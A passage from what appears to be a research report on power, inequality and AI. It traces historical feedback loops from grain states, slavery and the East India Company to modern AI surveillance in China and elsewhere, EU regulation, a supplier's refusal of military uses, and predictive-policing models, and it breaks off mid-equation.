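The evidence that this was a feedback loop is mixed. If wealth had compounded inside each town, towns should have become more unequal as they aged. *Housing inequality and settlement persistence are associated across the archaeological record* reports no relationship between how long people had already lived in a settlement and how unequal it was. Across whole networks, the gap in inequality between the top and bottom settlements kept growing for 8,000 years, but in nearly a straight line and much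 too slowly for anyone to notice in their lifetime. The rise in inequality sped up only in the highest-ranked towns, after about 4,500 years of farming.

The chance to leave also mattered, because a family that can farm somewhere else is hard to exploit. *Wealth inequality in the prehispanic northern US Southwest* (Kohler, Bird and colleagues, 2023) found higher inequality in Pueblo societies when less unoccupied farmland remained.

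Some later technologies were associated with more inequality and others with less. *Five thousand years of inequality in the Carpathian Basin* describes one account in which plough farming in Eurasia gave rise to a "warrior elite" who took control of more territory. Worldwide data support the role of warriors more than that of the plough. Riding animals were associated with more inequality, while ploughing was associated with slightly more in Asia and Europe but slightly less in the world as a whole. Iron smelting was associated with less inequality, and Washington State University's *New study reveals wealth inequality's deep roots in human prehistory* explains that iron often gave poorer people better access to tools.

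#### Shared rule and rule by one

Large societies could become more unequal than small ones, but some were much less unequal than others. Feinman, Quequezana and Green (2025), in *Assessing grand narratives of economic inequality across time*, analysed the same houses together with experts' scores of how far each society shared power. At sites with at least fifty measured houses, the number of levels in the political hierarchy accounted for 27% of the variation in inequality. Adding the score for autocracy raised this to 42%.

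The study also covered 29 collectively governed centres, mostly cities, that headed hierarchies of three or more levels. Only two were more unequal than the trend for autocratic centres. Athens, Teotihuacan in Mexico and Mohenjo-daro in the Indus valley were among the more equal cities, while Babylon and Assur were among the most unequal.

The most unequal places tended to be in regions with herd animals and metals, which a ruler could accumulate without much labour. Governments that shared power depended more on ordinary people's work. This is a close ancient parallel to the cooperation loop, in which a ruler who needs fewer people has less reason to treat them well. But Feinman and colleagues don't claim that herds or metals caused autocracy. The experts also based their governance scores partly on architecture, so the scores may overlap with the house sizes they are supposed to explain.

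### Crops that a ruler could take

Since Adam Smith, scholars have usually explained the first states by a food surplus. Farmers produced more than they ate, and the rest fed rulers, soldiers and officials. Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021), in *The Origin of the State*, think it mattered more whether anyone could take the food. Grain ripens all at once, so farmers have to store it for months, and a tax collector can find it and carry it off. Cassava is harder to take because it can stay in the ground until a family wants to eat it, and it rots soon after harvest.

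They argue that rulers could even create the surplus themselves. In an invented example, 100 farmers grow exactly enough grain for 100 people, and an elite begins to seize a fifth of each harvest. The population shrinks until 70 farmers remain. Each now has more land, so together they grow enough for 87.5 people. The elite takes enough for 17.5 people and leaves enough for the 70 farmers, so the population stops shrinking and the elite has a permanent income.

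To test the theory, Mayshar and colleagues used data on 1,248 pre-industrial societies, ranked on a five-step scale from no authority above the village to a large state. States might have made people grow grain, so a link between cereals and hierarchy wouldn't show which caused the other. They therefore used climate data to estimate how many more calories cereals could yield in each place than roots or tubers, and used this difference to predict which societies grew cereals. They estimated that relying mainly on cereals moved a society up by more than one step, for example from a large chiefdom to a state. Once they accounted for cereals, land productivity had no measurable effect.

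Regions suited to grain may differ from regions suited to roots in other ways, such as tropical disease. So they also studied what happened after 1492, when crops crossed the Atlantic in both directions and changed what farmers could grow almost everywhere. Across the territories of 159 present-day countries, political hierarchy increased where the new crops gave cereals a larger advantage over roots. Higher productivity alone again did not increase hierarchy.

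The tests agree, which is impressive, but each has weaknesses. Most of the 1,248 societies date from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and the direct evidence on taxes covers only 56 of them. The best farmland also tends to be where cereals do best, so the two effects are hard to separate. Grain might have strengthened rulers in some other way, perhaps because villages needed a leader to manage their stores.

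The theory implies a feedback loop, since taxes on grain can pay for soldiers who protect or seize more grain. It also implies a threshold, because a state survives only if its taxes cover the fixed cost of keeping bandits away. In the formal model, even a selfish elite leaves farmers better off than they would be among bandits, so people can be dominated without becoming poorer. Farmers' main defence was to plant crops that were harder to seize, where the climate allowed it.

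If the same reasoning applies to AI, the amount of wealth it creates may matter less than how easily a few people can take it. Data centres are about as hard to hide as granaries, which could help a tyrant seize them or a democratic government tax them.

### Cotton and coerced labour

Eli Whitney patented his cotton gin in 1794. It separated cotton fibres from their seeds, a job so slow by hand that most of the American South had grown little cotton for sale. Saving this labour made it profitable to use far more labour for planting and picking. Americans held about 700,000 people in slavery in 1790 and about 4 million in 1860.

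There is little doubt that the wealth and power planters gained from slavery helped them expand it further. They could spend their profits on more land and more enslaved people, and they had the political power to protect the system, for example through federal laws that forced the return of people who escaped to free states. The government also drove Native nations off much of the land that became cotton country.

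It is harder to tell how much the cotton gin contributed to the growth of slavery. The enslaved population grew by about 2.5% a year, which doubles it every 28 years. Growth stayed between 23% and 33% per decade, with no lasting acceleration. Congress banned the import of enslaved people from 1808, so most of the later growth came from births, and the gin can't explain all of it. The free population grew even faster, and the enslaved share of all Americans fell from 18% to 13%. The gin had a clearer effect on where people were held and what they were forced to do. Owners and traders moved roughly a million people from the older slave states to the cotton frontier, and broke up many families in the process.

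Acemoglu and the economist Alexander Wolitzky have modelled why a shortage of labour leads to coercion in some places and higher wages in others. A shortage makes each worker's output more valuable, so employers gain more by forcing people to work. But it also gives workers better alternatives, which makes them harder to keep by force.

Some invented numbers show how either effect can be the stronger one. Suppose a free worker grows cotton worth 100 and earns 40, which leaves the planter 60. If the planter uses force, each worker grows cotton worth 120. He spends 15 on food and 40 on overseers and patrols, and keeps 65. If a shortage then raises the price of cotton by half, he keeps 110 with free labour and 125 with forced labour, so his gain from using force rises from 5 to 15. But if nearby towns also start offering workers 60, he has to match that wage and keeps only 90 with free labour.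 If he must then spend 90 instead of 40 on overseers and patrols to prevent escapes, he keeps 75 with forced labour.

Both outcomes followed the Black Death, which killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century. Wages rose and serfdom declined in England, while lords in much of eastern Europe tightened serfdom over the following centuries. One explanation is that the east had fewer and weaker towns for peasants to flee to. AI would also have opposing effects in this model. It could weaken coercion by making coerced workers less valuable to their masters, but strengthen it by leaving those workers fewer other places to earn a living.

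American slavery was still profitable when the Civil War began in 1861, and it ended only because of the war. After abolition, sharecropping, forced convict labour and segregation kept most Black southerners subordinate for about another century.

### A company with its own army

The East India Company began in 1600 as a group of English merchants and ended up governing much of India. The Bloomberg columnist Gautam Mukunda sees it as a warning about AI companies. The Company won the right to collect taxes in Bengal in 1765 and raised them during the famine of 1769 and 1770, which killed at least a million people. It minted money, ran courts and had an army of about 260,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's. In the 1770s, nearly a quarter of the members of the House of Commons owned its shares or took its money.

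The East India Company also grew through a feedback loop, using taxes to pay soldiers who conquered more people to tax. This lasted about ninety years, until Britain took over the Company's army and territory after the Indian rebellion of 1857.

The Company was less independent than Mukunda suggests when he describes it as answerable only to its shareholders. It came close to bankruptcy in 1772 and had to ask the government for a loan. Parliament used the opportunity to start supervising it, gave ministers much more control in 1784 and ended its monopoly on trade with India in 1813. While the Company grew enormously in India, it was losing its independence in London to a state that did not rely on it for soldiers.

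Indians gained much less from the nationalisation of the East India Company than British ministers did, since the Crown then ruled them for almost another ninety years. A government that nationalises a company that has grown too powerful may keep the power the company built. Mukunda notes that no AI company has a quarter of a million soldiers, as the East India Company did, though he suspects that drones may make soldiers unnecessary.

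### Mass armies and the vote

The political scientists Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), studied the size of thirteen great powers' armed forces between 1600 and 2000. Armies became much larger once railways could carry and supply them. They shrank again in the late twentieth century, when accurate long-range weapons made large armies less useful. The French Revolution made little difference to the level of mobilisation, though it often gets the credit for creating the mass army.

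If rulers grant votes because they need soldiers, railways should have helped democracy and guided missiles should have harmed it. Some cases fit the first half of this prediction. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918, near the end of a war that had needed millions of soldiers. But Imperial Russia also moved huge armies by rail without becoming a democracy, and New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without fighting a mass war.

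The second half fits the evidence less well. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and many European democracies did so after the Cold War. None of them took the vote away from the people they no longer drafted, and many dictatorships became democracies in the same decades. So democracy can survive when governments need fewer soldiers, at least while they still need the same people as workers.

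*Is democracy a fad?* (Garfinkel, 2021) starts from Acemoglu and Robinson's revolt model, in which elites share power when refusing becomes too dangerous. Landowners had good reason to fear democracy, because voters could divide a large estate among themselves. Factory owners had less to fear, because a divided factory is worth little, its owner may be able to move his money abroad, and he benefits when taxes pay for his workers' schooling. Crowded cities, mass armies and long supply chains also made unrest more damaging to the elite.

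Automation would undo most of this. It would also give the elite more reason to fear voters, because many people might depend on welfare and vote for much higher taxes on the rich. Garfinkel sees the present as a period between industrialisation and full automation when conditions happen to suit democracy.

Garfinkel also argues from long-run history, and expects democracy to recede over several centuries. States have existed for about 5,000 years, but democracy has been common for only about 200. In ancient Greece it flourished for a couple of centuries and then largely disappeared. European witch-hunting also rose and fell within about two centuries, though Christianity and Islam have kept most of their gains for much longer. One reader objected that Garfinkel gives examples without counting how often such long trends reverse, and without a count the record can't support much confidence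 in either direction. Garfinkel admits that theories of why democracy spread are very hard to confirm.

### What has pulled hierarchies down

For most of human history people lived in small groups, many of which kept would-be rulers in check. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm surveyed dozens of small-scale societies and argued that their members deliberately enforced equality. When a man boasted or gave orders, the others mocked or ignored him. If he persisted, they might leave him behind, drive him out or kill him. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the group dominates anyone who tries to dominate its members.

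In this report's terms, such a group keeps a bully's gain below 1 before he has any followers. It can do this because everyone sees what he is doing and no one is much better armed than the rest. Kohler and colleagues think the growth of larger societies interfered with these customs, which would explain why inequality rose with scale.

The historian Walter Scheidel is much more pessimistic about reducing a hierarchy once it has become large. In *The Great Leveler* (2017) he argues that big reductions in inequality have nearly always come from mass warfare, violent revolution, the collapse of states or deadly epidemics. In Japan, for example, the richest 1% received about a fifth of all income in 1938 and only about 6% in 1945. The Pueblo record looks similar. According to Washington State University's *The roots of inequality* (2017), Kohler identified four periods of rising inequality there,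 each of which ended in violence and greater equality. The last coincided with the complete depopulation of the Mesa Verde area.

Feinman and colleagues could test Scheidel's view against only two great collapses. Inequality fell in England after Roman rule ended, as he would expect, but rose in central Mexico after the fall of Teotihuacan. The collectively governed cities they studied also suggest that institutions can keep inequality low without a catastrophe, though that is easier than reducing it once it is high. If Scheidel is right, automated armies would be especially worrying, because mass warfare and revolution reduced inequality largely through the actions of ordinary people with weapons.

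The end of British slavery doesn't fit his pattern well. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and freed the enslaved people of most British colonies in the 1830s, after decades of mass petitions. It paid their owners £20 million in compensation and paid the freed people nothing. Historians such as Seymour Drescher have argued that the trade was still profitable when Parliament banned it, so campaigners stopped a loop that was still running. Enslaved people also helped end slavery. Those in Haiti had already won their freedom in a revolution, and a large revolt in Jamaica in 1831 increased the pressure on Parliament.

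### Were most technologies simply absorbed?

The same history also supports a less alarming view. Printing, steam engines, electricity and computers made some people rich and powerful, but none created a ruling group that nobody could remove. Rivals copied the machines, workers found new jobs and governments passed new laws. On this view, AI would cause some painful decades and then become another ordinary tool.

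Workers can wait decades to share in the gains from new technology. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Wages caught up later, helped by further growth, unions and eventually a wider franchise. Technology has also sometimes strengthened an existing hierarchy, as the cotton gin strengthened slavery in the American South.

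Both readings rest on very few independent cases. The archaeological evidence comes from a thousand sites, but people first domesticated plants or animals in only about twenty places, and states arose independently in fewer still. The thirteen great powers copied one another's armies, so they aren't independent cases either. Historians also write far more about the East India Company, which conquered much of India, than about trading companies that hired guards and went bankrupt, so the well-known cases probably make such loops look stronger than they usually are.

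Every hierarchy described here also needed many people. Planters needed cotton pickers, and generals needed soldiers to send by rail. The East India Company's army was mostly Indian, and the rebellion that ended the Company's rule began when some of those soldiers mutinied. No earlier technology could replace most human labour. The nearest precedent is probably engines replacing working horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses had never owned property or voted, so their fate can't show how well those rights would protect people.

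## How states use AI for surveillance and repression, and what has stopped them

Police forces already use AI to recognise faces, read number plates and search personal records. These tools are far less powerful than the automated armies in arguments about coups, but researchers can study their effects by looking at what governments buy and do.

### Protests and police purchases in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of facial recognition in China, is the best test of whether AI and autocratic rule strengthen each other. Many economists had expected autocracy and innovation to conflict, because inventors have less reason to invest where a ruler can seize what they build, and because economic growth can weaken the ruler's hold on power.

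The researchers used news reports to find 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in Chinese prefectures (the level of government below the province) between 2014 and 2020. They searched almost three million government contracts for purchases of facial recognition, and used software registrations to track what 7,837 facial recognition companies produced. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

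The researchers also used the weather, because a simple comparison could mislead if a fast-growing city had both more protests and more money for police software. A thunderstorm can affect whether people protest that day, but it gives the police no obvious reason of its own to buy facial recognition three months later. A statistical procedure searched 18 weather measures and their combinations for the ones that best predicted local unrest, especially on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China. The researchers could then look only at the unrest that the weather predicted.

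They found that police bought more facial recognition after quarters with more unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher (about 18 more events), purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter, or roughly 0.7 of an extra contract in prefectures that averaged 1.7 a quarter. The main weather-based estimate is nearly twice as large, at 0.38 standard deviations. But that method includes a random step, and when the researchers repeated it with a hundred different random starting points, the median estimate was 0.24. The effect looks real, but these estimates leave its size uncertain.

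Police departments also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. This is one of the few direct measurements of the cooperation loop, in which a ruler replaces people who might refuse an order. The hiring change is only a small step in that direction, since officers at desks can refuse too.

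The purchases also seem to have reduced unrest. Weather that usually led to unrest had less effect where police had already bought a lot of facial recognition. An increase of one standard deviation in those purchases cut the weather's effect by about a quarter, and facial recognition combined with cameras cut it by half or more. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, nor did AI bought by schools, hospitals and other public bodies.

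This second finding is less secure than the first. The police chose where to buy AI, whereas no one could influence the weather, and the places that bought AI may also have tightened control in other ways. Beraja and colleagues checked several other possible explanations, including police hiring, earlier unrest and the career ambitions of local leaders, and none explained the result. Their basic estimate is significant only at the 10% level, but reaches the usual 5% level with some of the added controls.

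The companies also benefited. In the two years after its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. Police contracts give companies money and large collections of images, and software trained to recognize faces in a crowd can also be useful in a shop. These companies also became three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting, a large increase given that only about 1% of them had ever exported.

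Because companies that win police contracts may simply be better companies, Beraja and colleagues compared them with companies whose first contracts came from non-police agencies in places with similar levels of unrest. The police contractors still produced about ten more products. When the researchers adjusted for the size of the company and the contract, the difference fell to four and could have been due to chance. They think this adjustment removes too much, because the money is one of the ways a contract helps. They also say that most of the new products were small advances.

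### Does this loop speed up?

The loop closes, at least for facial recognition in China in those years, but the study measures each link separately and doesn't estimate the loop's gain. Nobody has tested whether the companies' additional software made the next round of policing more effective, and if it didn't, the loop would stop there.

This loop also partly limits itself. Unrest leads the police to buy AI, but the AI reduces unrest, so they have less reason to buy more. The benefit of buying more AI also runs out. In the study's main estimate, unrest-prone weather has an effect of 0.92, and each standard deviation of AI reduces that effect by about 0.23, so four standard deviations would remove almost all of it. To keep growing, the industry would need other customers, such as shops, banks or foreign governments.

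The researchers don't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI, or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression. They accept that an autocrat could still break the loop by seizing successful companies. They also couldn't tell whether facial recognition drew money and talent away from other kinds of AI.

Their data end before China's largest recent protests. In November 2022, people in many cities, including heavily watched Beijing and Shanghai, held up blank sheets of paper to protest against Covid lockdowns. Police later tracked down many of them, but within weeks the government had dropped most of the restrictions. A fast-spreading variant and a weak economy probably influenced that decision as well. Still, the case suggests technology that discourages small local protests may be much less useful when people in many cities protest at once.

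### Customers abroad

Exports could keep the loop growing after unrest at home has fallen. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) documents 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI from 2008 to 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

| Average number of deals per importing country | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
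|---|---|---|
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

The study finds that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI, relative to how much other advanced technology they import. In total, mature democracies bought more than twice as much as they did. Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more surveillance AI from China in years of unrest. Their imports hadn't been rising beforehand, they didn't buy more of China's other advanced technology in those years, and mature democracies showed no such pattern.

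Elections and other institutions tended to weaken in countries at about the time they imported surveillance AI. In a 2024 Taipei Times article, the researchers attribute both to a government's attempt to gain more control, rather than blaming the imports for the decline. They also report suggestive evidence that weak democracies and autocracies that imported a lot of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest were less likely to become mature democracies later.

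The data come mostly from company announcements, so they miss secret sales and don't show how buyers used the systems. American companies might be less willing to announce sales to dictators, but excluding the United States hardly changes the results. A ruler who imports his surveillance also remains dependent on foreign engineers he doesn't control to maintain it.

### Arrests in place of public services

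Surveillance can also hurt people who never protest. According to *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020), a dictator usually doesn't know who his serious opponents are, so he has to keep the whole population fairly content, for example with public services. Digital surveillance helps him find his opponents, so he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

Suppose a town of 100,000 people includes 500 who would lead an uprising. The ruler could prevent it by spending $100 per person on clinics and roads, or $10 million in all. Or he could spend $2 million on a surveillance system that finds the 500, and $5,000 to imprison each of them. This would cost $4.5 million, but the town would go without the clinics and roads.

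The choice depends on how accurate the system is. If it also flags 2% of the other residents, the ruler imprisons another 1,990 people. His costs rise to almost $14.5 million, and the clinics become cheaper. The two options cost the same when the system wrongly flags about 1.1% of the other residents.

Xu tested the theory by comparing Chinese counties before and after they introduced digital surveillance. Local governments with surveillance spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. This supports the prediction in Acemoglu and Robinson's revolt model that an elite concedes less when revolts become less likely to succeed. A count of protests would therefore understate the harm, because protests could decline while public goods are also being cut.

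### Xinjiang

The harshest documented system is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in China's Xinjiang region. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) describes how officials use it to combine medical, biometric, location and utility records with digital communications, mostly those of Uyghurs, a largely Muslim minority. Officials can also record religious activities, such as donating to a mosque. Several cameras that feed the system use software built to pick out Uyghur faces.

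In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious, according to a leaked government bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. Officials sent 15,683 of them to what the bulletin calls education and training, and detained another 706 on criminal grounds. China's government has said the camps were vocational centres that helped prevent terrorism. In 2022 the United Nations human rights office concluded that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity.

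The AI that collected the information was much more advanced than the method for deciding whom to detain. Investigators found that the system applied simple rules to those decisions and treated facial expressions and skin pores as signs of danger. A government that doesn't mind locking up innocent people can do enormous harm with a very inaccurate system.

Xinjiang's system also needed many people. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted advertisements for roughly 90,000 security jobs there in the year to July 2017. The technology greatly extended what police could do, but the regional government had not yet reduced its dependence on people. Ethnic persecution is an old form of oppression, but officials had a newer ability to keep watching millions of individuals through records of their everyday lives, long after a checkpoint stop or house search was over.

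### Similar systems, different governments

Sania and colleagues compared the Xinjiang platform with five other systems, tracing each from conception to current use. In both democracies and autocracies, they found features that make abuse easier: broad data sharing, weak rules and safeguards that users could ignore. They had expected these features to differ greatly between the two.

| System | Official purpose | What investigators reported | Later status |
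|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang platform, China | Public security | Mass detention of Uyghurs | Expanding |
| Sfera, Moscow | Paying metro fares by face | Police had detained 141 people over protests by 2022 | Expanding |
| Lavender, Israel (used in Gaza) | Identifying militants | About one in ten identifications wrong | Reportedly no longer in use, but unconfirmed |
| Flock, United States | Solving crimes with number-plate cameras | Police gave vague reasons for their searches | Expanding |
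| Facial recognition vans, Britain | Finding suspects | Officers had wide discretion over use | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck, Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | Tests wrongly flagged more applicants without Dutch citizenship | Scrapped by the city |

Lavender is the only one of the six that recommends whom to kill. The Israeli military says that analysts check each target against international law and its own rules. Investigative reporters found that some analysts spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly checking that the target was male. If those reports are right, those analysts made the final decision but had little chance of catching a mistake.

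Moscow's fare system shows how a system's purpose can change. The city introduced it as a convenience for passengers, but it uses the same cameras and face data that police need to find protesters. People who had joined past protests told reporters that police arrested them before major holidays, when nobody had yet organised anything.

Surveillance can spread without a central plan. Police, businesses and homeowners' associations in more than 6,000 cities use cameras from Flock, a private American company, and many share the data. In 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that a Texas officer had searched cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff's office said it was worried about her safety. Informal sharing has also given federal agencies access to data that some states' laws were meant to keep from them.

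Quite different governments have also used facial recognition recently. In 2025 American immigration officers began using a phone app called Mobile Fortify to check people's faces against government databases. The same year, United Nations investigators reported that Iran was using facial recognition and drones to enforce its rules on women's headscarves. People who care about freedom may still support the technology for its use against crime. London's Metropolitan Police credited live facial recognition with more than 900 arrests in the year to September 2025, including some of suspects in violent crimes.

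The finding that abuse-prone features don't follow regime type is useful but easy to overstate. Sania and colleagues chose only six systems, relied on public sources in English, and looked for features that enable abuse, leaving those that prevent it for later work. The consequences also differed greatly among these cases. Officials in Xinjiang used their system to detain people on a huge scale, whereas Amsterdam tested its system, found that it performed worse than the existing method, and abandoned it. Much of the difference depends on whether anyone outside the system can stop it. A democracy that lost those outside checks would already have much of the equipment needed for repression.

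### What frightened people don't tell their rulers

Even with more data, autocrats may still struggle to get accurate information, because people who fear punishment hide what they think and officials who fear their superiors send them good news. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials reported enormous harvests that didn't exist. The state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved.

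The political scientists Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts argue that AI also has this problem, because of its training data. An AI model learns to recognise discontent from examples of people expressing it. If censors delete those examples and frightened people stop writing them, the model has less to learn from and becomes a weaker tool of repression. In an earlier study, Yang and Roberts trained language software separately on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopaedia, and on the uncensored Chinese Wikipedia. The software learned quite different associations for words such as "democracy".

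*Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 essay in *Foreign Affairs* by Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, argues that AI can reinforce an autocrat's mistakes. If a ruler lets AI guide his policies and then judges the results using data distorted by fear and propaganda, the AI may learn to treat its mistakes as successes. Democracies can expose such errors through elections and a free press, although the essay warns that AI can damage public debate there too.

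This objection is strong for systems that judge opinions but weaker for those that identify people. Facial recognition can identify a man at a march even if he has never criticised the government in writing, and the evidence from Chinese prefectures suggests that it reduced unrest despite heavy censorship. An autocrat can also train his models on text from freer countries, as Yang and Roberts point out, or on private messages, where people may be less careful.

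The problem might matter in a case like the town with 500 opponents. If the system wrongly flags only 0.5% of the other residents, arrests cost about $7 million, which is still less than clinics. If fear makes the data worse and the error rate rises to 2%, arrests are no longer cheaper. But this reasoning assumes that the ruler wants to save money, and officials in Xinjiang accepted both the expense and the errors.

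So bad information probably limits how well an autocrat governs more than how firmly he controls people. He might catch almost every known dissident and still be surprised when a disastrous policy turns millions of loyal citizens against him. Farrell, Newman and Wallace still worry, because a ruler who believes his own propaganda may also start a war he can't win.

### Bans in Europe

The European Union has tried to prohibit some of these uses before they spread. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned several practices:

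- Nobody may use AI to score people on their social behaviour or character if this leads to disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life. A city couldn't refuse someone housing because of a score based on library fines, for example.
- Police may not use AI to predict that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits.
- Police may use live facial recognition in public only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person, stopping an imminent attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. They normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority first.

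These bans have large gaps. The Act doesn't cover military or national security uses. Police can still run recorded video through facial recognition, under looser rules. They can also use AI to help assess a suspect using verifiable facts linked to a crime, even though predictive policing can reinforce its own errors through the data it produces. The ban on social scoring may be less important than it sounds, because even China has no single score for every citizen. Its social credit system is mostly a collection of separate blacklists and company records.

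Enforcement is weakest against public authorities, where the danger may be greatest. A company that breaks a ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each country decides how far regulators can fine its own public authorities. Many countries missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their regulators, and by the end of that year no regulator had publicly announced a fine under these bans.

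Hungary gave the AI Act an early test in March 2025, when its parliament passed a law that allowed the authorities to ban Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Civil rights groups argued that this broke the Act because attending a march is not a serious crime. The European Commission didn't stop the law before the Budapest march in June. At least 100,000 people came, and police later said they would take no action against those who had attended. The size of the crowd probably protected people more than the AI Act did, because fining 100,000 people would have been much harder, and politically much riskier, than fining a few hundred.

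### Judges and city councils

Courts have stopped some systems, but often only until governments rewrote the rules. In 2020, a Dutch court ended the use of SyRI, a system that searched government records for signs of welfare fraud, because it violated the right to private life. That year, the English Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where. The police changed their policies and resumed using it. By 2025, 13 British forces were using facial recognition vans, and Britain still had no law specifically governing their use.

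In a third case, Russia ignored a ruling by the European Court of Human Rights. Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro in 2019 with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police apparently used facial recognition to find him, and a Russian court fined him. The European Court ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. By then Russia had left the Council of Europe, the body that oversees the European Court's judgments, and its police kept using facial recognition.

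American law has a different weakness. In 2018 the Supreme Court decided that police usually need a warrant to obtain a person's past movements from a phone company, but government agencies have since bought similar location data from commercial brokers without one. Some local governments have limited surveillance themselves. Austin, Texas, let its Flock camera contract lapse in 2025, and Evanston, Illinois, ended its own. But Flock's network operates in more than 6,000 cities, so losing two barely shrinks it, and drivers from Austin are still recorded in the next town.

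### A supplier's refusal

A company that sells AI can also refuse some of the uses a government wants. In 2025 Anthropic won a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. The company refused to let the department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree.

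The department argued that an elected government, not a private company, should decide how the military uses what it buys. It said mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and that the department had no interest in doing it. Anthropic replied that the law had not kept up with the technology. Agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and AI can combine these into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. The company also said today's models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

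Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the United States had normally reserved for firms linked to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes but said its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. After public criticism, it strengthened the wording on surveillance.

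Anthropic sued in March. On the 26th, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the president's order and Hegseth's designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Anthropic therefore remained shut out of Defense Department contracts that month, though it could still work with other agencies. Neither court decided whether a supplier's limits should bind the military.

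Both sides have a serious argument about domination. If one company could veto a government's use of an essential technology, its unelected executives would hold great power. But a promise to obey the law protects people only as well as the law does, and whoever controls the government may be able to change the law or interpret it as they please.

How much a company's refusal achieves depends largely on the government's alternatives. If five companies can supply a system, all five have to refuse to block the sale. If each independently had an 80% chance of refusing, the chance that all five would refuse would be about one in three. But the chances aren't independent, because each refusal makes the contract more valuable to the remaining companies. A government could also run an open-weight model, whose published parameters it can use and change without the developer's permission. Experiments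 can separately test whether the models themselves would refuse.

A soldier who refuses an order has a similar problem, since someone else may carry it out. Soldiers can make refusal safer by acting together, and AI companies could do the same by agreeing on common limits. After the government's treatment of Anthropic, each company has more reason to wait for another to go first.

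## How automated decisions about people reinforce themselves

Automated decisions about jobs, loans, benefits and routine police patrols can harm people without anyone intending it, whereas police who track down protesters are usually carrying out somebody's policy. The unintended harm can reinforce itself when an organisation trains a model on its past decisions, uses the model to make new ones, and trains the next version on the results. If the organisation sees results only for the people or places the model picked, it may never discover what the model got wrong.

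### Two districts and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies this loop with a model simple enough to run by hand. A police station has one officer and two districts. An urn holds balls of two colours, one colour for each district. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If she finds a crime, she adds another ball of the same colour. The balls represent crime records, and the draw represents software that sends police where the records are.

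Suppose the districts have equal amounts of crime, and the urn starts with one ball for each.

| Day | Balls (A, B) | Chance of patrolling A | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 50% | She goes to A and finds a crime |
| 2 | 2, 1 | 67% | She goes to A and finds nothing |
| 3 | 2, 1 | 67% | She goes to A and finds a crime |
| 4 | 3, 1 | 75% | She goes to B and finds nothing |
| 5 | 3, 1 | 75% | She goes to A and finds a crime |
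| 6 | 4, 1 | 80% | |

By the sixth day the officer has an 80% chance of going to A, though B has just as much crime. A's chance lead tends to last, because she rarely visits B and so rarely finds anything there. In the long run A's share of patrols settles at a random level. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every level is equally likely, so there is a one in five chance that one district ends up with more than 90% of the patrols. If it starts with 30 balls for A and 10 for B, perhaps because of an old prejudice, A's share stays at 75% on average. The loop has a gain of 1, meaning that it preserves the prejudice but doesn't increase it.

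The result changes if the districts differ even slightly. Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of her visits to A and 11% of her visits to B. Ensign and colleagues prove that B will eventually get all the patrols. If patrols were proportional to crime, which is their standard for a good result, B would get only 52%.

The shift toward B can take a very long time, though. Without random variation, an urn with 100 balls for each district would need about 24 million new crime records before B got three-quarters of the patrols. If B had twice as much crime as A, about 1,000 would be enough. Software that discards old records drifts faster, because recent discoveries make up more of its data.

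Residents also report crimes themselves, wherever the officer happens to be. When the station records these reports too, A's long-run share of patrols, x, is the solution between 0 and 1 of

Dx² − (D + R)x + Rs = 0

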